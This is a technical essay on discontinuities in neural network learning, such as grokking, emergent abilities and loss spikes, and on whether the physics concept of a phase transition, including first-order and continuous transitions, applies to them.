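# Kinds of discontinuity in neural network learning

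## Four kinds of sudden change in neural network learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training sets those values so that the function fits a collection of examples. Most networks improve gradually during training, but some changes are sudden. A network may make no visible progress for a long time and then master its task quickly. A large language model may do sums that smaller models of the same design get wrong. A small change in a training setting may determine whether a network learns a rule or only memorizes examples. The error of a training run that was going well may rise sharply within a few steps. Researchers have called many of these changes phase transitions, a term that has an exact meaning in physics, where it covers changes such as the melting of ice. It is unclear whether that meaning fits all of these changes, or any of them.

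### The vocabulary of training

A network's adjustable values are its weights, or parameters, and the parameter count is the number of them. Its units form layers, and the width is the number of units in a layer. The eight GPT-3 language models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) range from 125 million parameters and a width of 768 to 175 billion parameters and a width of 12,288.

Loss measures how wrong a network's answers are. For a language model, it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Training loss is computed on the examples used to set the weights. Test loss is computed on examples not used in training, so it shows whether what the network learned applies to new data. Accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right, is a coarser measure and can stay constant while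 the loss changes.

A training step is one update of the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, give the simplest rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Many runs add weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. One version adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so under the rule above each step also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. The decay therefore takes effect over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

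Finally, a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two runs of a 162-million-parameter model with the same configuration but different seeds, and the loss spiked in only one of them.

### Changes over training time

The simplest case is abrupt learning, in which the training loss in a single run plateaus and then drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced it with a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind current language models. The network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and must output a moving sum. The first output repeats the first number, and each later output is the remainder when the sum of two neighbouring numbers is divided by 17, so an input that begins 3, 9, 12 should give 3, 12,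 4. The loss barely decreased between about step 50 and step 150, then fell rapidly to its optimum. During the plateau, the network already got the first output right, which only requires copying.

That experiment drew 256 fresh examples at every step, so training loss and test loss were practically the same. Grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data, requires the two to differ. The name comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic in which 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the rest. It answered the training half almost perfectly before step 1,000. On the other half, it showed very little sign of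 generalizing until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The rise looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, but by these figures it may have taken up most of the run. A recent example with finer measurements shows the same pattern. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a small network learning addition modulo 17 fitted its training data by about step 400. Its test accuracy passed 50% at about step 7,000 and 90% at about step 10,500, so the climb between those two points took nearly nine times as long as memorizing the training data.

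The criteria researchers use to identify grokking measure the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) records the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99% and the first at which test accuracy reaches 90%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if training accuracy reaches 100% and test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) later. Neither criterion requires test accuracy to rise steeply, so a run can qualify as grokking without any sudden change.

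### Abilities that appear with model scale

The relevant variable for GPT-3 is size. Its developers tested it mostly through in-context learning, in which a model solves a new task from examples in its input. A prompt might contain a few dozen solved additions followed by an unsolved one. Despite the name, the model's weights don't change, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise defines the practice by the absence of parameter updates.

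Given such prompts, the largest GPT-3 model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, a jump from the next size down, which has 13 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used this pattern to define emergence, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They placed the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, whereas *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* puts the big jump after that size. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to where scores start to rise and the second to where they rise most. Still, eight models can locate a threshold only roughly. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so the published scores don't show what happens in that range.

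The eight models also differ in more than size. All were trained on 300 billion tokens, but from the smallest to the largest, the number of layers rises from 12 to 96 and the learning rate falls by a factor of ten. Wei and colleagues plotted scores mainly against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, and suggested viewing emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Researchers also dispute how much such jumps result from the way a test scores answers.

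### Thresholds in data

A change in the amount or variety of data is easy to misclassify because it resembles both of the cases above. Power and colleagues also trained networks on different shares of the equation table, this time for combining permutations of five objects. When the share was around 25 to 30%, removing one more percentage point of the data raised the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Compounded over five points, that increase means five to eight times as many steps. If all the runs stop at the same step, they will therefore succeed above some share of the data and fail below it, and that threshold depends partly on when training stopped.

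Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, can matter as well as the quantity of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a simplified model of in-context learning in which low task diversity leads to memorizing the training tasks and high diversity leads to solving new ones.

The resemblance to a training curve arises because training steps use data. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, 150 steps use 38,400 examples, so the horizontal axis could be relabeled "data", but the curve would still show the history of one network. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), a model learns to fill in missing entries in a matrix, and its loss drops suddenly during a single training run, with the share of visible entries fixed. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which accuracy jumped across models trained on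 datasets of different sizes.

### Boundaries in a phase diagram

Researchers can also vary two settings at once, train a network at every combination and plot the outcomes as a coloured map, called a phase diagram. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents one for an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, or 7,560 combinations. Each network trained on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, and each finished run was labelled as memorizing, grokking, forgetting or non-fitting.

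Where weight decay is weak, the learning rate $\eta$ along the border between memorizing and grokking is inversely proportional to the weight decay $\lambda$, as one would expect if generalizing takes a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Pracher and colleagues' formula implies that doubling the number of training steps would halve the learning rate at which grokking begins for a given weight decay. That stretch of the border therefore separates the networks that generalized before training ended from the rest. Other borders on the map have different causes. For example, the theory predicts that beyond a certain weight decay the network can no longer learn the rule, however long it trains.

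### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss. During the training of the 375-billion-parameter flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. If the loss has its usual definition, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from around 40% to under half a percent. The run later went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, which erased the damaged stretch. Another spike in the same run rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, lasted a single step, and did no harm. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient language-model training, notes that recent work distinguishes narrow spikes, which recover by themselves, from wide ones, which need intervention.

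Unlike the other three kinds of change, a spike can subside and may leave the network much as it was. After abrupt learning or grokking, the network can do something it could not do before, and an emergent ability is a lasting property of the larger model.

### One run or many

The table sets the cases side by side. The control variable is the quantity that varies when someone reports a sudden change.

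| Kind of change | Control variable | Kept fixed | What jumps | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change over training time | Training steps | Network, data source, settings | Training loss (abrupt learning) or test accuracy (grokking) | One run, at successive steps |
| Ability that appears with scale | Parameter count or training compute | Model family and test; for GPT-3, also the number of training tokens | Score on a task | Many, typically one per size |
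| Threshold in data (variant) | Amount of data or task diversity | Network and, usually, number of steps | Accuracy on unseen examples or new tasks | Many, one or more per amount |
| Boundary in a phase diagram | Two settings, such as learning rate and weight decay | Network, task, number of steps | Type of outcome | Many, one per combination |
| Loss spike | Training steps | Network, data source, planned settings | Training loss, upwards | One run, at successive steps |

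The last column is easy to overlook because all these results can be plotted as a line that bends sharply. A curve over training follows one network, and neighbouring points on it are a few updates apart, so a researcher can compare weights saved just before and just after the drop. A curve over scale or data connects the end points of separate runs, so the line between two points doesn't show how any one network changed. In the plots of Wei and colleagues, for example, "each point is a separate model".

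With one run per model size, a lucky seed at one size may look like a threshold. Averaging over seeds helps, but it can hide differences between runs. A mean accuracy of 67% over three seeds may come from three mediocre networks, or from two that learned the rule and one that learned nothing. If the loss drops suddenly in every run but at a different step in each, the averaged curve falls gradually.

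### What the name would add

Authors use "phase transition" to mean quite different things. For Wei and colleagues, it is a dramatic change in behaviour that one could not have foreseen from smaller systems. Barez and colleagues use it broadly for qualitative shifts over scale or training, and say they do not assume discontinuity. "Emergence" is no more precise. Gopalani and Hu note that it covers apparent jumps over parameters, data and training steps. In these senses, a phase transition is little more than a steep change that researchers noticed.

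Other researchers are stricter about the term "phase transition." *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a caution from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, which makes the term a metaphor. Zhao considers the term merely qualitative unless its user specifies an order parameter and a limit in which some measure of the system's size grows without bound. An order parameter is a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two regimes. The limit is required because physicists locate the true discontinuity there.

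Once the two regimes and what grows are specified, calling a change a "phase transition" rather than a "steep curve" adds the testable prediction that the change should become sharper as the system grows. For a loss spike, it is not even clear at the outset what the two regimes would be or what should grow. We therefore ask of each kind of change whether "phase transition" describes anything about it that "steep curve" would leave out.

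## What a phase transition is, and whether a finite network can have one

In physics, a phase transition is a singularity in a quantity called the free energy, meaning a point where the free energy or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. Under very general assumptions, no system with finitely many parts has such a point, and that includes every neural network. But boiling is a standard example of a phase transition, and a kettle of water has finitely many molecules. Physicists and philosophers disagree about how to reconcile these facts, and the same disagreement applies to neural networks.

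### Free energy and the order parameter

The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, shows what free energy is. It has $N$ sites, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). A state is one complete assignment of spins, so ten sites have 1,024 possible states. The energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree and when spins point along an outside magnetic field. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, a philosophical study of emergence, starts from the standard rule for the probability of a state $s$ with energy $E(s)$ at temperature $T$:

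$$p(s)=\frac{e^{-E(s)/kT}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_s e^{-E(s)/kT},\qquad F=-kT\log Z.$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and Boltzmann's constant $k$ converts temperature into energy. The derivatives of the free energy $F$ are measurable quantities. For example, the rate at which $F$ falls as the field rises is the total magnetization. Dividing that by $N$ gives the average spin, which is the order parameter here. It is close to +1 if nearly all spins point up and close to −1 if nearly all point down.

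Each phase, such as ice or liquid water, has its own free energy, calculated by summing over only the states in that phase. If a phase consists of $W$ states that all have energy $E$, its free energy is $E-kT\log W$. This can be low because the energy is low or because the phase has many states. Ice has lower energy, but liquid water has far more possible arrangements of its molecules. The second term matters more as the temperature rises, and ice melts at the temperature where the two free energies are equal.

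### Why a finite system has no singularity

For a finite magnet, $Z$ is a sum of finitely many positive terms, each of which varies smoothly with the field and with temperature above absolute zero. The sum is therefore smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too. This means $F$ has no corners, and the order parameter, which is one of its derivatives, cannot jump.

With a single spin, the average is $\tanh h$, where $h$ is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. It rises gently from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly downward to strongly upward. With many interacting spins at low temperature, most of the rise happens in a narrow interval around zero field. The interval shrinks as $N$ grows, but the curve stays smooth at every finite $N$. The jump exists only in the large-size limit, where we track the free energy per spin as $N$ goes to infinity.

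Butterfield notes that this argument is robust but not a rigorous theorem about every system. The need for the infinite limit was not always obvious to physicists, and Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

In 1952 Chen-Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee traced the singularity to the zeros of $Z$, where its logarithm is singular. As Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) point out in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, $Z$ for a finite lattice is a polynomial in a suitable variable, and none of its zeros lies on the positive real axis, where the physical values are. The zeros occur only at complex values of the field or temperature. As the system grows, the zeros become more numerous and may approach a point on the positive real axis. If they do, the limit can have a singularity there. Otherwise the limit is smooth near that point, and a steep change there is only a crossover.

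### A two-state example

Suppose that a system of $N$ units has two collective states, A and B, and that all the units change together. Let $d$ be the amount by which B's free energy per unit lies below A's, measured in units of $kT$. The total difference is then $Nd$, and the chance of finding the system in state B is

$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nd}}.$$

The two states are equally likely at $d=0$. The chance of B rises from 10% to 90% as $Nd$ goes from $-\ln 9$ to $\ln 9$, so the width of the rise in $d$ is $2\ln 9/N$, or about $4.39/N$. That is 0.44 at $N=10$ and 0.0044 at $N=1{,}000$. For $10^{23}$ units, roughly the number of particles in an everyday object, the rise is far too narrow for any instrument to resolve. Physicists use the term "rounding" for this spreading of a jump over a finite width.

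The partition function here is proportional to $1+e^{-Nd}$, and its Lee-Yang zeros nearest to $d=0$ are at $\pm i\pi/N$. Their distance from the real axis is 0.31 at $N=10$ and 0.0031 at $N=1{,}000$, so it shrinks in proportion to the width. In the limit of infinite $N$, the free energy per unit is the smaller of the two states' values, which has a corner at $d=0$.

The narrowing in the first case comes from the units changing together, not from their number alone. If each unit is in A or B independently of the others, the average share of units in B is $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for any $N$. The rise from 10% to 90% then has a width of 4.39 in $d$ for both ten units and $10^{23}$ units, so it is a crossover.

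A real magnet has more than two possible states, because its spins can also form a patchwork of upward and downward regions. In *Surface Induced Finite Size Effects for First Order Phase Transitions*, Borgs and Kotecký proved that at low temperature the magnetization of a cubic magnet still follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from small corrections, with a width inversely proportional to the number of spins. If the magnet has free surfaces and the two phases have different surface free energies, the curve's midpoint shifts by an amount inversely proportional to the length of the cube's edge, which is much more than the width. A researcher can therefore measure a very sharp threshold at one size that is still some way from where it would be for an infinite magnet.

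### Why finite training is smooth

The probability rule above describes a system in equilibrium. An ordinary training run is not in equilibrium, but a similar argument applies to it. Under the simplest training rule, each step subtracts $\eta\nabla L(\theta)$ from the weights, so if the loss is smooth, the new weights are a smooth function of the old weights and the learning rate $\eta$. Composing finitely many smooth functions gives a smooth function, so after a finite run with the data and their order fixed, the final weights vary smoothly with the learning rate and the initial weights.

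They can still vary steeply. Take a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac12\theta^2$. Each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta$, so 1,000 steps multiply it by $(1-\eta)^{1000}$. That factor is about 0.00004 at $\eta=1.99$ and about 21,000 at $\eta=2.01$. Raising the learning rate by 1% therefore changes the outcome by a factor of nearly 500 million, even though the outcome is a polynomial in $\eta$ and so varies smoothly. A true discontinuity appears only in the limit of infinitely many steps, at $\eta=2$, where the weight switches from shrinking to zero to growing without bound.

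Networks with ReLU units are an exception. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input through if it is positive, so its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1. A tiny change in the initial weights can move the unit's input across that kink for some training example. The gradient then jumps, and the final weights may jump with it. A single unit can cause this in a network of any size, so it has little to do with the collective change that physicists call a phase transition. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such kinks. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyses two of these, one using the error function (an S-shaped curve) and the other using squaring.

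Accuracy jumps for the more trivial reason that each answer counts as right or wrong. On a test with 1,000 questions, the score moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

Training steps, parameters and examples come in whole numbers, and one can draw a smooth curve through any list of values at whole numbers, so the question of continuity does not arise until one defines a limit. A discontinuity needs a variable whose possible values get closer together as the system grows, such as the share of all possible examples that the network trains on. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 ordered pairs of inputs, so that share can change only in steps of about 0.01 percentage points. A larger modulus makes the steps smaller, and in the limit the share can take any value from 0 to 100 percent.

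### What could go to infinity

The obvious way to enlarge a body of water is to add more water at the same density, but there are several ways to enlarge a network, and each removes something from the problem.

| What grows | What becomes simpler | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Random differences between initial networks average out | In one common version, the learning of new internal features |
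| Input dimension | Overlaps between weight vectors fluctuate less | The structure of real data, since many theories assume random inputs |
| Number of training examples | Training loss approaches test loss | Memorization, if the network stays the same size |
| Task size, such as the modulus | The share of examples in the training set becomes a continuous variable | The network's limited capacity, unless the network grows too |
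| Training time, in units of the plateau | The drop after the plateau shrinks to an instant | Whatever happens during the drop |

Zhao warns that a theorem about very wide networks whose features barely change may explain why training converges but not how features form.

Theorists often let several quantities grow together, and the result depends on their relative growth rates. In the model of in-context learning that Zhao describes, the number of training tasks and the length of the prompt grow in proportion to the input dimension, while the number of training sequences grows in proportion to its square.

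Rubin and colleagues also use a joint limit. In one of their models, a network learns a fixed target function, and the order parameter is the overlap between the weights of a hidden unit and the weights that define the target. The logarithm of the probability of a given overlap is proportional to the input dimension $D$, which thus has the same role as $N$ in the two-state example. The dimension, the width $M$ and the number of examples $n$ all grow, while the combination

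$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 D M}$$

stays fixed. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the scale of the output weights. For one choice of target, the transition is at $u\approx 30.2$.

This limit has a true singularity, but to make the calculation tractable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They say this removes the generalization effects associated with grokking, including the gap between training and test performance. They report that the same changes in internal features also occur with finite datasets, where the gap is visible. The theory therefore supports a transition in what the units represent more directly than it supports one in the delay that researchers call grokking.

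Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use task size as the system size in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They train one fixed type of transformer on addition modulo $p$ for increasing primes $p$. They argue that changing the width, depth or parameter count would compare different classes of model, whereas a larger prime gives a larger version of the same task. The choice is sensible for the range they study, but they acknowledge that $p$ could not be increased indefinitely. Their network has a width of 128, and its capacity would start to limit the result at a large enough $p$. A strict limit as $p$ goes to infinity would probably require a network that grows as well.

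Time is different from the other four, because it can produce a jump in a system with a single variable. Suppose that some measure of progress $x$ starts at a small value $x_0$ and grows at the rate $x(1-x)$. Then

$$x(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)}},\qquad t_0=\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0},$$

which is the S-shaped curve of the two-state example again. The rise from 10% to 90% always takes 4.39 units of time, but the wait $t_0$ before the midpoint becomes longer as $x_0$ becomes smaller. As a fraction of that wait, the rise takes 0.64 when $x_0=10^{-3}$ and 0.064 when $x_0=10^{-30}$. In the limit of ever smaller $x_0$, the rescaled curve is a step. There are no parts here that could change together, so a sharp drop on this time scale is not evidence of a collective change.

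### Metastability

Free energy determines which state a system will most likely be in after unlimited time, but a real system may not reach that state. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, even though ice has lower free energy, because an ice crystal must reach a certain size before it can keep growing. Physicists call such a state metastable.

The problem can get worse as the system grows. If all $N$ units have to cross a barrier together, and the barrier is $b\,kT$ per unit, the typical waiting time grows like $e^{Nb}$. With $b=0.02$, that factor is 1.2 at $N=10$ and about 485 million at $N=1{,}000$. The larger system has a much sharper transition but may not go through it in the time available. The order of the limits therefore matters, because the system settles in the state with the lower free energy if time goes to infinity first, but stays where it started if $N$ goes to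 infinity first.

Training runs have a fixed length, so a boundary between networks that found the general rule and networks that did not may lie where the two solutions have equal free energy, or where the time needed to find the general rule exceeds the length of the run. Longer runs can distinguish the two, because only the second kind of boundary should keep moving. The data threshold of Power and colleagues and the border between memorizing and grokking in the map of Pracher and colleagues both depend on when training stops, so neither can simply be a line of equal free energy.

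It is also unclear whether an ordinary training run has a free energy. Gradient descent without noise can remain in a valley of the loss forever, so it need not have an equilibrium to approach. Rubin and colleagues avoid both difficulties by adding random noise to the updates and assuming that training continues until equilibrium. This makes their free energy well defined, but it also means their theory doesn't predict how long a network takes to generalize.

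### Three positions on finite systems

In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender stated the puzzle of the boiling kettle as a conflict between plausible claims. Real systems are finite and have phase transitions. Phase transitions occur when the partition function (strictly, the free energy) has a singularity. Statistical mechanics describes these transitions, but in it finite systems have no singularities. According to *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022), Callender suggests that people take the singularities of thermodynamics too seriously, and that finite systems can show the relevant behaviour without them.

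**The strict position** is that a phase transition requires a singularity, so finite systems cannot have one. Lavis and colleagues quote the physicist Leo Kadanoff, who wrote that the "existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". They also cite Ilya Prigogine, who held that the infinite limit ultimately defines the states of matter. The philosopher Robert Batterman accepts that real systems are finite but holds that we cannot understand their transitions without the infinite idealization. He thinks a large finite system does not even approximate the singularity, because a smooth curve differs in kind from a jump.

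In Zhao's definition of a candidate for emergence, too, every finite curve is smooth and the curves approach a limit that changes sharply. On the strict reading, then, a family of networks can have a phase transition in its limit, but no trained network has gone through one. Zhao is less strict about grokking, describing it as a possible switch between a memorizing and a generalizing minimum of a free energy without specifying what would have to become infinite.

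**The approximating position** is that a finite system can have a phase transition if its behaviour is close enough to that of the infinite limit. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system is singular. Lavis and colleagues object that a square of four spins would then have a phase transition at the critical temperature of the infinite magnet. Requiring $N$ to be large avoids this, and water boiling in a kettle still counts as a phase transition.

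Mainwood also worried that one can take the limit in more than one way, and that the choice decides whether a given system has a transition. This worry is fairly mild for water but seems serious for networks. The same small transformer belongs to one family in which the width grows and to another in which the modulus grows. One family might have a transition while the other has only a crossover, so we can't say whether the network undergoes a phase transition without naming the family.

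Lavis and colleagues prefer a definition that starts from finite systems. They use the term "incipient singularity" for cases where some property, such as the slope of the order parameter or the height of a peak, grows without bound as the system gets larger. Measurements at a single size can't establish this growth. A one-dimensional chain of spins, for example, has a peak in its heat capacity but no transition at any temperature above absolute zero. They add that no experiment could establish a true singularity in water, since that would take infinitely precise control, so the belief that nature contains singularities is an extrapolation.

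Batterman replies with an argument about the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces blocks of units with single units and tracks how the interactions between units change. The interactions stop changing at fixed points, which determine how the system behaves near a transition. Batterman argues that finding these points requires repeating the replacement infinitely many times. Lavis and colleagues answer that the method's equations connect two finite systems of different sizes, and that one can often solve them directly for the fixed points. On this view, the infinite limit is useful for classifying transitions, but one can do the calculation without it.

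The approximating position suits networks best, because it applies to networks that people can train and it can turn out to be false. But networks have far fewer than $10^{23}$ units, so they are more like the small systems that physicists simulate on computers, where rounding is easy to see. Physicists infer the infinite-size limit from how the rounding changes with size. Bi and colleagues apply this method to grokking. They reject claims of a transition based on fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run, since a crossover can produce the same curve.

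**The loose position** calls any qualitative shift a phase change. Barez and colleagues use the term this way, and Wei and colleagues in effect do too. This works as a description and can direct attention to changes that deserve study. However, it would also cover the independent units whose change never sharpens, and the single variable that grows along an S-shaped curve. It also makes whether a change counts as a phase change depend on how someone draws the graph. The independent units' rise, with its width of 4.39, looks gentle on an axis from −5 to 5 and abrupt on an axis from −500 to 500.

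## First-order and continuous transitions

When ice melts, it turns into water that is about 9% denser, with no stable state in between. Iron's magnetization instead shrinks gradually as the metal warms towards 770°C, reaches zero at that temperature and stays there. Melting is a first-order transition, at which the order parameter jumps because the preferred state switches from one distinct state to another. Iron undergoes a continuous transition, at which the order parameter changes continuously but not smoothly. Physicists also call this a second-order transition, after Paul Ehrenfest's classification, which numbers transitions by the lowest derivative of the free energy that jumps.

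### Landau's potential

In 1937 the physicist Lev Landau proposed writing the free energy as a function $V$ of the order parameter $m$. The system's state is the lowest point of $V$. The function itself changes smoothly with temperature, so any abruptness comes from the way its lowest point moves. The simplest case is

$$V(m)=a\,m^2+b\,m^4,\qquad b>0,$$

where $a$ falls as the system cools. While $a$ is positive, $V$ has a single valley at $m=0$. When $a$ becomes negative, that point turns into a hilltop with a valley on each side, at $m=\pm\sqrt{-a/2b}$. The valleys start at zero and move apart without a jump, but the square root makes them move infinitely fast at first. This is a continuous transition.

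A cubic term changes the picture:

$$V(m)=a\,m^2-c\,m^3+b\,m^4,\qquad b,c>0.$$

As $a$ falls, a second valley appears away from $m=0$ at $a=9c^2/32b$. At $a=8c^2/32b$ the two valleys are equally deep, and the lowest point jumps from $m=0$ to $m=c/2b$. The valley at zero disappears only at $a=0$. While both valleys exist, a system can remain in the higher one, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. This is called metastability.

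### Two weight layers and three

A network with one weight per layer and no nonlinearity is enough to show both kinds. Its input is 1, its target output is 1, and its actual output is the product of its weights. Weight decay adds $g/2$ times the square of each weight to the loss. For a given product, this penalty is smallest when all the weights are the same size, so a single number $w$ describes the best network. With two layers, the loss is

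$$\tfrac12(1-w^2)^2+g\,w^2=\tfrac12-(1-g)\,w^2+\tfrac12w^4.$$

Apart from the constant, this is Landau's first potential with $a=g-1$. The minimum is at $w^2=1-g$, so the output falls linearly as the decay gets stronger and reaches zero at $g=1$. The lowest possible loss is $\frac12-\frac12(1-g)^2$ for $g<1$ and $\frac12$ for $g>1$. Its slope is continuous at $g=1$, but its second derivative jumps from −1 to 0, so the transition is second-order.

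With three layers, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-w^3)^2+1.5\,g\,w^2=\tfrac12+1.5\,g\,w^2-w^3+\tfrac12w^6.$$

For very small $w$ the decay term outweighs $w^3$, so there is a valley at zero for every positive $g$. Any other flat point must satisfy $g=w-w^4$. The right-hand side peaks at about 0.472, where $w^3=\frac14$, so for larger $g$ the only valley is at zero. Below that value there is a second valley, which is as deep as the one at zero when $g\approx0.397$ and $w^3=\frac12$. The best output falls from 1 to 0.5 as $g$ rises from 0 to 0.397, and then jumps to 0.

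Training need not follow the best output. Suppose we train the network at $g=0$ and then raise $g$ slowly, continuing from the current weights. The output does not collapse at 0.397, because the network is still in a valley. It shrinks to 0.25 at $g\approx0.472$, where the valley disappears, and then collapses to zero. If we then lower $g$ again, the network without noise stays at zero as long as there is any decay. This dependence on the direction of the sweep is called hysteresis.

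Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive both thresholds for linear networks of any depth. For a target of 1, their formulas give these values:

| Weight layers | $g$ at which the two solutions have equal loss | Best output just below that $g$ | $g$ at which the nonzero solution disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.5 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.667 | 0.385 |
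| 10 | 0.101 | 0.889 | 0.290 |

With more layers, the first threshold shrinks towards zero and the second shrinks towards 0.25. A deep network can therefore keep a useful solution at decay strengths far above the point where a useless solution has lower loss.

These are true discontinuities, even though the networks have only a handful of weights. The rule that finite systems have none applies only above absolute zero, and here the network sits exactly at a minimum of the loss, without noise. With noise of strength $T$ and unlimited time, the probability of each $w$ is proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$, so $1/T$ plays the role of the number of units $N$ in the two-state example. If the two valleys are about equally wide, the three-layer switch spreads over a range of about $4.65\,T$ in $g$, or roughly 0.05 at $T=0.01$ and 0.005 at $T=0.001$. The barrier between the valleys is about 0.034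 high at the switch, and the waiting time grows like $e^{0.034/T}$. This factor is about 30 at $T=0.01$ but more than $10^{14}$ at $T=0.001$, where the switch would be very sharp but the noise is too weak to cause it in any practical amount of time.

### One hidden layer or several

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that the same contrast holds for linear networks of any width that predict a single number. Their order parameter is the size of the last layer's weights, which is zero only if the network outputs zero for every input. With no hidden layer (linear regression), there is no transition at any positive decay strength. With one hidden layer (two weight layers), there is a second-order transition where the decay strength equals the strength of the correlation between inputs and target. With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order.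 In the limit of infinite depth, the lowest loss itself jumps as soon as the decay is above zero, which agrees with the shrinking first threshold in the table.

The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. When Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers, the result depended on the initial weights. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.3 favoured the useful solution, and weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 favoured the zero solution. Over a wide range of decay strengths, one of the two groups got stuck in a minimum that was not the lowest. Networks with the S-shaped tanh activation had transitions of the same order as linear networks. The argument relies on the network being nearly linear when its weights are small, so it may not cover ReLU networks.

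The proof does not use a large-size limit, and for one hidden layer the threshold does not depend on the number of parameters. This makes the term "phase transition" exact, but there is no longer a prediction that larger networks change more sharply. Instead, the change becomes sharper as noise decreases. Ladewig and colleagues leave open whether the transitions would also exist in noisy networks as model size goes to infinity.

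They also extend the result to tasks with several outputs. Such a task can split into independent directions, each with a strength $\eta$ that measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs predicts one pattern in the outputs. With one hidden layer, the network loses each direction when the decay strength reaches its $\eta$. With two hidden layers and $\eta$ values of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the formula gives points of equal loss at 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080, so the error rises in three jumps as the decay gets stronger. The split is exact only for suitable data, such as uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Still, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found a similar series of jumps when they trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits. They marked four transitions besides the point where the network stopped learning anything, but did not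 try to interpret them.

### Signatures in training runs

The most obvious sign of a first-order transition is a jump in the final result as a setting varies. But a continuous transition can also look like a jump when the setting is sampled coarsely. In the two-layer example, $w$ is zero at $g=1$ and already 0.1 at $g=0.99$. Averaging can make a real jump look gradual. Ladewig and colleagues averaged over at least 1,000 random training sets and got a smeared transition, because each training set has its own threshold.

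Hysteresis is stronger evidence. Testing for it requires sweeps in both directions, with each run starting from the weights of the previous one. If the sweep is too fast, any slow system lags behind and produces a loop, whether or not it has two valleys. A slower sweep should shrink such a loop quickly, whereas a loop caused by a high barrier barely changes. Sweeping in only one direction also gives a biased threshold. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the transition typically appears at a stronger weight decay than the one at which the two valleys have equal loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, the training algorithm and the initialization.

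Near a first-order transition, both states are possible at the same settings, which physicists call coexistence. Training runs that differ only in their random seed may then give results that fall into two separate clusters (a bimodal distribution), as happens in some language models. The state that more runs reach is not necessarily the one with the lower free energy.

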